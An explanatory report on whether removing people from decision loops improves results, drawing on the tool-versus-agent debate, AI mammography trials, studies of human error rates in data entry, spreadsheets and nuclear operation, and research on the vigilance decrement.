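# Does Taking People Out of the Loop Improve Performance? The Evidence on Human Attention, Speed and Error

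## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop, and how could one tell whether it helps?

Automation seldom moves all of the work from people to machines at once. Usually a person stays in the process to approve what the machine produces, or to watch it and take over when it fails. Engineers and lawyers describe the human as being in, on or out of the loop. As AI spreads through medicine, finance and office work, employers and governments have to choose among these arrangements. One common reason for leaving the human out is that people are the weak part of the process, because their attention fades, they react slowly, they make slips, and each can master only a few fields.

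### In, on and out of the loop

Breast cancer screening is a useful example. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists each read a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without knowing the other's verdict. If both find it normal, the hospital tells her so. If either finds something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If those tests leave any suspicion, a biopsy settles it.

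Suppose the hospital buys software that reads mammograms. It could keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. Here, a radiologist would approve the software's proposed verdict before any letter goes out. With a human on the loop, the software would send the letters while a radiologist watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, or AI alone, the hospital would use the software's verdict without anyone changing or approving it.

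Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate that must open before anything comes out, and a person on the loop to a switch that can stop a process which otherwise runs by default. On this definition, a radiologist who signs hundreds of verdicts a day without really looking is still in the loop, because no letter leaves without the signature. A colleague who studies every image, but whose consent nobody needs, is only on the loop. From the label, a reader can learn who can block a result but not whether anyone's judgement improves it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" for roughly this reason. They think writers and vendors use it to suggest safety without explaining what the human does or whether it has any effect.

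A person can also be in the loop for one decision and out of it for another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. So "take the human out of the loop" is unclear unless it specifies which decision. Dembrower and colleagues, for example, tested AI alone only for the first reading, and radiologists still held the discussion that decided on recalls.

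Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is the default today, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, wanted to reduce human involvement step by step as confidence in the system grows.

### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether people should keep the final say is older than today's AI systems. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a research group that worried about superhuman AI pursuing its own goals. He offered Google Maps as a better model of what such AI could be. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both start by calculating which action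 would maximise some quantity given the data. A tool then shows the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action.

Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky thought the tool should be "our default picture" even of very advanced AI. He thought it would be extremely useful and much safer. Some people had objected that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that this would be reckless, and that the right response was security measures to stop them.

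In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition will decide the matter, with tools losing to agents. Much of the argument is about the people who use the tools. They are slow, which limits the speed of any process that depends on them, and they make mistakes. Gwern writes that human error is now the overwhelming cause of airline accidents, and that it is unclear whether a pilot overseeing the autopilot makes the flight safer on balance.

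Gwern's most detailed case is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the humans, often not grandmasters, left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. These teams still won many games. From about 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. By then the human's role was mostly to prepare openings.

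People who rely on a machine also lose the skill to check it, which Gwern compares to drivers following GPS directions. Eventually they introduce more errors than they correct, and competition then drives them out of the loop. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop falls behind firms that don't, and an air force short of drone pilots comes under pressure to have the ones it has approve the machine's decisions without really checking them. Gwern grants that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop this, but expects the pressure to remain.

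The other half of the essay argues that an AI that can act should become more intelligent than one that only answers questions, because it can also choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. This argument may well be right, but it has less to do with the human in the loop than it seems, because a hospital could train its software by any method and still have a radiologist approve every diagnosis.

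Some writers accept the point about lost skill in the case against people but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents click through so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The writers treat the decay of the overseer's job as a fault in current products and want developers to redesign it.

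The airline example is weaker because accident records include the crashes that pilots caused but not those they prevented, for example by noticing that the autopilot was wrong. Pilots could therefore prevent more crashes than they cause even if human error accounts for a high share of accidents.

The competitive argument, even if correct, predicts what firms will do, not whether the work will improve. Gwern acknowledges that replacing a person with an AI may be profitable even if the AI is inferior in many respects, as long as it is cheaper or faster. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter said Gwern had won the debate because developers were turning their models into agents as fast as they could. That is a fair verdict on the adoption forecast, but it doesn't show how the agents compare with a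 tool used by a competent person.

Karnofsky also changed his mind on a related question, the risks of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he once suspected the tool-agent distinction explained why so few experts worried about these risks, but that he had since come to take them seriously.

### Two claims, three measurements

Gwern's argument conflates the claim that people have limits with the claim that removing them from the loop improves the result. Testing people on their own can establish the first claim but not the second.

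A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers and the radiologist misses 20, so that the radiologist is plainly the worse reader. Suppose also that they miss cancers independently of each other. They will both miss the same cancer only 2 times in 100 (0.1 × 0.2), and a hospital that follows up every scan that either of them flags will catch 98. If the hospital instead follows up only the scans that both of them flag, it will catch 72 (0.9 × 0.8), which is worse than the software manages alone. The radiologist has the same limits in both cases. What changed is the rule for combining the two verdicts. (Real readers tend to stumble over the same difficult scans, so the true gain from the first rule would be smaller, and that rule also adds up both readers' false alarms.)

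To find out whether removing the person helps, then, one needs three measurements on the same task: the person alone (*P*), the AI alone (*A*), and both together (*B*). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two outcomes from them. With higher scores meaning better performance:

- Augmentation: *B* > *P*. The person with AI does better than the person alone.
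- Synergy: *B* > *P* and *B* > *A*. The person with AI does better than either alone.

Removing the person improves the result when the AI alone (*A*) performs better than the person and AI together (*B*). We can't tell whether this is true from augmentation, which means that *B* is better than the person alone (*P*), because *B* can be well above *P* and still below *A*. We also can't tell from a lack of synergy, which means that *B* is no better than the higher of *A* and *P*, because the person may be the better of the two, and then the AI should be removed instead.

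Vaccaro and colleagues recount an experiment that makes the difference vivid. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | yes | no |
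| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | yes | yes |

Removing the person would have raised accuracy on the hotel reviews but lowered it by 17 points on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which fits both results but remains a hypothesis.

Most experiments don't measure how well the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on people working with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether the person improves on what the AI would do alone. The three-way test, which compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, also leaves out tasks that neither can do without the other.

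### Hits, misses and false alarms

"Percent correct" works well enough as a measure for birds but badly for scans, because so few scans show cancer. Screening found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women in the Stockholm trial. A reader who called every mammogram normal would have missed all of those cancers and still been right about 99.5% of the time by that count.

Signal detection theory, the standard way to describe tasks such as reading scans for cancer, distinguishes two kinds of error. A miss is passing a scan that contains cancer as normal, and a false alarm is flagging a healthy woman's scan. Flagging a scan that contains cancer is a hit. The hit rate is the share of cancers that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans flagged.

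Two different things move these rates. One is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"): how well the reader can tell cancer from healthy tissue at all. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reader wants before raising the alarm. A nervous reader with a low criterion gets more hits and more false alarms without seeing any better. The formula for sensitivity removes this effect:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

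Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Another reader with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms has a d′ of 0 − (−2), which is also 2. The second reader misses three times as many cancers, but the two discriminate equally well, and the hospital could bring their results closer by asking the second to call cancer more readily. Software also has a criterion. In the Stockholm trial it was a cut-off score of 53.4, which the researchers fixed before the trial began.

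*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The trial compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These rates give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so the gain came from better discrimination rather than a greater readiness to recall women. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is a different quantity from d′.) Radiologists stayed in the loop throughout, so the trial measured augmentation and had no AI-only group.

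To combine studies that measure performance in different ways, researchers use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If radiologists without AI average 70 points, radiologists with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5, which by convention is a medium-sized effect. Because g has no units, it can put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn in the 2026 analysis that this does not make gains in them equivalent for practical decisions.

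### Better at what?

"Performance" can mean accuracy, speed, cost or the final outcome the work is meant to achieve, and a single study can give different results for each. An early example is *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, which drew on a British trial of an older kind of software. One reader with the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it (7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

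Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that in MASAI, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, with 29% more cancers detected. The number of cancers that surface between screenings, after a scan that looked clear, matters more to the women. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the uncertainty around the ratio runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This was enough to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, but not that it was better.

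The Stockholm trial comes closest to testing whether the radiologist should be removed from the first reading. Among the same 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI led to 261 detected cancers and 1,556 recalls, and AI alone led to 246 detected cancers and 861 recalls. Part of this difference follows from the design. A scan went forward if either reader flagged it, so adding the radiologist could not lower either count. Whether the radiologist improved the result depends on whether detecting 15 more cancers is worth 695 more recalls, each of which means worry and further tests for a woman.

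An average can hide this kind of trade-off. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that it may be worth keeping a person alongside a cheaper, more accurate machine if the person prevents rare but very costly errors. They recommend scores that weight each type of error by its expected cost. Many of the experiments they collected reported only overall accuracy.

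## How often do people make mistakes in careful, detailed work?

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, and it is easy to lose track of what was counted as an opportunity. A typist who gets 3 fields in every 1,000 wrong has an error rate of 0.3% per field, but if each form has 100 fields, about a quarter of the forms will contain a mistake. Both rates are correct, and people will probably quote the one that supports their case.

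### Copying data

Copying figures from a form into a computer is routine office work. People who run clinical trials have measured its error rate for decades, because wrong entries can distort a trial's results. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled measurements from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong, or about 1 in 350. When two people typed in the same forms independently and a third settled the differences, the rate was 0.14%.

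People did much worse when they had to read through patients' charts and pick out the facts that a trial needed. The pooled error rate for this work was 6.57%, more than 20 times the rate for typing, and single studies ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%. Someone reading a chart has to find the right entry and interpret it before copying it, which probably accounts for most of the gap. (Optical scanners, the typists' mechanical rivals at the time, got 0.74% of fields wrong.)

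Garza and colleagues warn that researchers count errors and fields differently, which alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. The apparent benefit of typing everything twice is also a factor of two and comes from comparing different studies, so it is weak evidence on its own. Different counting rules can't plausibly explain a 20-fold difference.

### Spreadsheets

In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) brings together 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for set problems. On average they got 3.9% of the cells wrong. Programmers have similar error rates. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Panko concludes that people make errors in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental steps, whatever the field.

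According to Panko, error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months in a job, and beginners make at most about twice as many errors as experienced workers. Most of the errors are not lapses of attention. In one experiment, 45% were errors of logic, such as choosing the wrong formula, 31% were omissions, and only 23% were mechanical slips, such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. A more alert person would presumably make fewer slips but could still choose the wrong formula.

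For *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) had trained auditors check 50 spreadsheets used by organisations that included a bank, an energy company and a state government agency. The auditors found that 0.87% of the 270,722 formulas gave wrong results. The figure rises to 1.79% if it includes poor practices that can cause trouble later, mainly typing a number directly into a formula.

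Before this audit, the usual estimate was 5.2%, from one of Panko's earlier reviews. Powell and colleagues traced most of that figure to a single source, whose auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9% of the cells in first drafts. Some of those issues may not have been errors, and the developers revised the drafts six times on average before finishing. Without that source, the estimate falls to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

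The most quoted figure in this field is that 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors. Panko gets it from 85 audited spreadsheets, and Powell and colleagues happened to get the same percentage from 50. The news report *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) repeats the figure, but it describes a literature review led by Pak-Lok Poon, so the number probably comes from the older audits. "Critical" is too strong, because 86% of the spreadsheets Powell and colleagues audited had errors that produced wrong results, and they did not measure how many of those results affected a decision.

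### How small errors add up

A rate of about 1% per formula and a rate of about 90% per spreadsheet are compatible because a spreadsheet has many formulas. If a person gets each cell wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a sheet of *n* cells contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If someone gets only 0.5% of cells wrong, which is better than any of the spreadsheet averages above, a 200-cell sheet has a 37% chance of having no errors (0.995^200) and a 63% chance of having at least one. At the 0.87% error rate that Powell and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one error rises to 83%. To have a 95% chance of a flawless sheet, the person would have to make no more than one error in about 3,900 cells. The same arithmetic applies to anything that works in many steps, including software.

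The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff at four research sites entered the data twice and looked for discrepancies. At one site, Dioro, 2.12% of fields were wrong, and each of the 1,533 people in the study had about 690 fields. If the errors had been independent, almost every person's record would have contained at least one. Only 44% did, and those records averaged 33 errors each. This could happen if, for example, a clerk skips a line and puts everything after it in the wrong place.

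Errors cluster in spreadsheets too, because people copy a faulty formula down a whole column. The 2,353 wrong results that Powell and colleagues found came from only 281 mistakes. Seven of the 50 workbooks had no wrong results, while in the worst one 17% of the formulas were wrong. Applying the probability formula to an average error rate will therefore overstate the share of spreadsheets that contain an error and understate how bad the faulty ones are.

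### Predicting errors in power plants

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear power plant need to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake, such as leaving a valve open, without waiting for accidents to supply the data. The methods they use are called human reliability analysis. The best known is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, set out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who wrote the handbook, used the data they had and filled the gaps with expert judgement.

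*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes the procedure. An analyst breaks a task into small steps and looks up a "nominal" error probability for each one in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the way one error can make another more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to failure. A simpler method, SPAR-H, starts from two nominal values, 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosing a problem.

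HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker than THERP. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal probability, and then picks from a list of 38 "error-producing conditions". Each condition has a maximum multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges what proportion *a* of its full effect applies:

error probability = nominal probability × [(*m*₁ − 1)*a*₁ + 1] × [(*m*₂ − 1)*a*₂ + 1] × …

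In Bell and Holroyd's example, an operator has to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure, for which the nominal probability is 0.003. The operator is inexperienced (*m* = 3, *a* = 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (*m* = 6, *a* = 1) and underestimates the risk (*m* = 4, *a* = 0.8). The factors are 1.8, 6 and 3.4, so the error probability is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4, or about 0.11. Bad conditions have turned a task that goes wrong 3 times in 1,000 into one that goes wrong 1 time in 9. (The review also gives an upper bound of 0.58 for this example, but the numbers printed beside it give 0.33. Even specialists in human error make arithmetic slips.)

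The multipliers come from published experiments, supplemented by judgement where the evidence is thin. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Julie Bell and HEART's inventor, Jerry Williams, went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data. They estimated that time pressure multiplies the normal error rate by about 11, distraction by up to 4 and boredom by only 1.4. People are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, but for some of these they had found no new evidence either way.

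*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the main tests of how accurate the resulting probabilities are. In the most favourable test, by Barry Kirwan, 30 analysts used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error rates for 30 tasks. The analysts did not know the true rates, almost all of which came from observing plants or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate. That accuracy is useful for telling a dangerous task from a safe one, but the standard is very loose. If the true rate was 1%, any estimate from 0.1% to 10% counted as a success. The test also left out the diagnosis of unfamiliar faults.

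In a European exercise, 15 teams estimated the chance of human error in the same power-plant tasks. Their estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude, even after the organisers had them all analyse the same failure. Teams using THERP, a method for predicting human error rates, took their numbers from different tables. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, that many of the older methods lacked a strong basis in data. They think the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions unreliable. They have been gathering error data from simulators, accident records and experiments to support a replacement method.

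The same task can have very different error rates in different circumstances. For the International HRA Empirical Study, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had 14 licensed crews respond to emergencies in a full-scale simulator in Norway. In one scenario, a tube had burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator it was and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the standard version, but only 7 did in a harder version where some of the radiation indicators also failed. With so few crews, the true failure rate in the standard version could still be almost 20%.

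A nominal error probability like 0.003 is a rough planning figure and shouldn't be quoted as a measured property of people. The conditions matter at least as much as the person, and an employer can often change them. Giving people more time or a working indicator may remove more errors than replacing those people would.

### Inspecting parts and reading scans

In *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts*, See (2015) tested how well 82 inspectors found defects in parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. In preliminary results from such inspections, See reported accuracy from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others.

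Almost any laboratory test of inspection is unrealistic because it has plenty of defects to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested what happens when targets are rare by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

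Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that the volunteers see about as well as before but want more evidence before saying "yes", because they have learned that the answer is nearly always "no". As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. This is sensible if all errors are equally bad, but not when looking for bombs or tumours, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

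The effect also occurs among experts at their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), slipped mammograms that showed cancer into a screening clinic's ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same mammograms in a test where half of the cases showed cancer. A hospital that relied on the test would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half. Software with a fixed cut-off, like the program in the Stockholm trial, doesn't become less likely to flag cancer after a long run of healthy scans.

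People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small spots that can indicate cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

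The radiologists in the gorilla study had not been asked to look for gorillas and had no reason to expect one, so the 83% miss rate doesn't show that they generally miss obvious things. They also found far more nodules than untrained volunteers did. To address the complaint that a gorilla was unrealistic, Williams, Drew and colleagues used a scan containing a large breast mass in *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021). When told to look for lung nodules, 66% of radiologists failed to report the mass, compared with 3% when told to report anything important. The radiologists' eyesight and training were the same in both cases, so most of these misses came from how the researchers had defined the job.

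### Lawyers reading the same documents

A biopsy can eventually show who was right in a mammography trial, but much office work has no such test. In American lawsuits and merger investigations, for instance, a company has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers traditionally read each document and mark it as relevant or not, and the only way to check their decisions is to ask other lawyers.

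*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared separate reviews of the same documents. The telephone company Verizon had paid lawyers to review its files when it bought a rival, MCI, and the researchers had two new teams review a sample of 5,000 of those documents. The new teams agreed with the original decisions on 76% and 72% of the documents. The original lawyers had marked only about a tenth of the documents as relevant, so a reviewer who marked everything irrelevant would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. The new teams picked out only 49% and 54% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant.

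These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows which team was right. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, and some from real differences over what counts as relevant, which would remain even if every reader were perfectly attentive.

Grossman and Cormack compared manual and software-assisted review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). They used results from a government-run competition in which a senior lawyer made the final decision on disputed documents. Human reviewers who read everything found 59% of the relevant documents on average, and only 32% of the documents they selected were relevant. Teams that used software to do most of the sorting found 77%, and 85% of their selections were relevant. People still trained the software and checked some of its choices, so the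 study did not test software alone.

The software of 2011 learned which words were associated with relevant documents. Language models can now read a document and answer questions about it. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared practising lawyers with several products built on these models. At least one product beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, including answering questions about a document and extracting information from it. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts. These tasks have clearer answers than judging relevance does, so they are easier to score, but they leave out the part of document review on which lawyers disagree most.

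### What a second checker adds

The usual remedy for human error is to have someone else check the work. In an experiment by Panko, individual inspectors found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83%. At the individual rate, two inspectors working independently should find 86% (1 − 0.37²) and three should find 95% (1 − 0.37³).

The main reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose, for illustration, that any inspector has a 95% chance of finding each of the easy errors in a spreadsheet and a 31% chance of finding each of the hard ones, and that half of the errors are easy and half are hard. One inspector will then find 63% of the errors on average, two will find 76%, and three will find 84%, because the extra inspectors mostly find the easy errors again. Real errors differ at least as much. In an experiment that Panko cites, experienced developers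 searched a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14.

People also check less carefully when they trust whoever did the work. The Sandia National Laboratories handbook accounts for this with five levels of dependence. Let *N* be the probability that a checker working alone would miss an error. The table gives the probability of a miss once a colleague has made the error, with *N* = 1% as an example.

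| Dependence on the colleague | Formula | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

These formulas rest on judgement, and the true values surely vary between workplaces, but they show how much dependence matters. Two people who each err 1% of the time will both err once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 200 under high dependence.

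A second person may add very little. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports another of Panko's findings, that groups of four detected two-thirds more spreadsheet errors than individuals did, but pairs did not do significantly better. Choosing what to recheck is also difficult. See's early results suggested that rechecking the parts inspectors felt unsure about might improve accuracy, but in the finished experiment it did not do so effectively.

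How people check work matters, as well as how many people check it. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, typing data in twice removes far more errors than reading entries aloud or looking them over, even if the same person types them both times. People looking over a finished entry tend to see what ought to be there, while retyping it produces a fresh version that the computer can compare with the first.

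Checking people's work and correcting their mistakes doesn't necessarily lead them to make fewer mistakes later. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, researchers repeatedly audited a data manager's entries and corrected the mistakes, but the error rate in later phases did not fall.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory error rates can be higher or lower than those in real work. People building spreadsheets in experiments got 3.9% of cells wrong, compared with roughly 1% in working spreadsheets. Radiologists, however, missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory test. Working spreadsheets have usually been in use for some time, so their owners have had a chance to notice mistakes. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or more.

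The spreadsheet figures also differ partly because auditors miss errors. Powell and colleagues think their own figure is almost certainly too low, since they had only the spreadsheets and could seldom tell whether the data typed into them were right. In the experiments that Panko reviews, the average detection rate was 60%. If Powell's auditors caught the same share, the true error rate would be about 1.5%.

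People also catch many of their own slips. Panko describes research in which people solving statistical problems often paused to look over their recent steps, and found errors they had not suspected. Software companies remove roughly 90% of the errors in a program before they deliver it, but testing takes up a large share of their effort. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing on the page to notice.

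Many of the errors that remain do little harm. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that data-entry mistakes in the four drug trials it covered had only a limited effect on the estimated infection rates and on how the researchers classified the drugs' efficacy. Other errors matter a great deal, but a count of wrong cells gives a misspelt label the same weight as a misplaced decimal point in a price.

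Panko mentions a study of how often drivers hit the wrong pedal. The project's director had worried it would be too rare to measure, but it happened about once an hour. Drivers crash far less often than that, because they nearly always notice and move their foot in time. A fair comparison with a machine would therefore count only the errors that people fail to correct and those left in the machine's output.

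## Does attention fail during long tasks, and why?

An average error rate can hide a change over the course of a shift. If people start well and get worse, the average overstates their error rate in the first half-hour and understates it in the last, and an employer could avoid many errors by shortening the shift. Psychologists call this pattern the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less or respond more slowly the longer they keep watch.

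### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. The observers were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

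Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes Mackworth's laboratory version of the job. A 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, advancing by the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so at most about 1 movement in 100 was a skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

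Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Later experiments with many other tasks produced a similar curve. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Shalev concludes that people cannot maintain performance over long periods, which seems too strong given that the early loss was about 10 percent and the later decline was slow.

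Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline, and found that the half-hour break restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing, could also reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The telephone result is hard to interpret. People in that group had to watch the clock while waiting for a message, and the waiting made them worse overall. They improved sharply when the message came after an hour, but Shalev says it encouraged them to try harder, so the improvement could have come from the interruption, the encouragement or both. Mackworth gave another group a second display and warned them that an aircraft on it would enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should be on high alert and expect more signals. This made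 no difference. Perhaps urging works only when it comes in the middle of the watch, or perhaps any call would have improved performance.

The curve is an average over people as well as signals. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that individual results rarely follow it closely. Brian Shackel, for example, took the clock test in 1952 over several nights without sleep and got no worse, according to Gizmodo.

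### Three ways to miss more targets

People who detect fewer targets late in a watch may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion or stopped looking for part of the time. Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about which of these happens.

Suppose an observer starts a watch with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2. An hour later, hits have fallen to 69% and false alarms to 7%. Since z(69%) is 0.5 and z(7%) is about −1.5, d′ is still 2. The observer discriminates as well as before, and only the criterion has moved, by about half a standard deviation. The table compares this case with two others in which hits fall by the same amount.

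| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Later, not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

A researcher who records only hits can't tell whether an observer has become less sensitive, adopted a stricter criterion, or looked away. An observer who looks away is easy to misread even when the researcher also records false alarms, because the results resemble a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, though the observer has neither problem while looking at the screen.

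Klein and Feltmate trace the argument to two experiments from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter about what they reported as a target, while d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets, held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that d′ fell. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and an occasional brighter flash as the target, and again found no sign of a fall in d′.

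By the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman seemed to have reconciled these results. In one of his experiments, listeners had to either detect a tone in a burst of noise or notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would with a stricter criterion, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for the loudness task at the faster rate. In the earlier studies too, sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, and even then not always.

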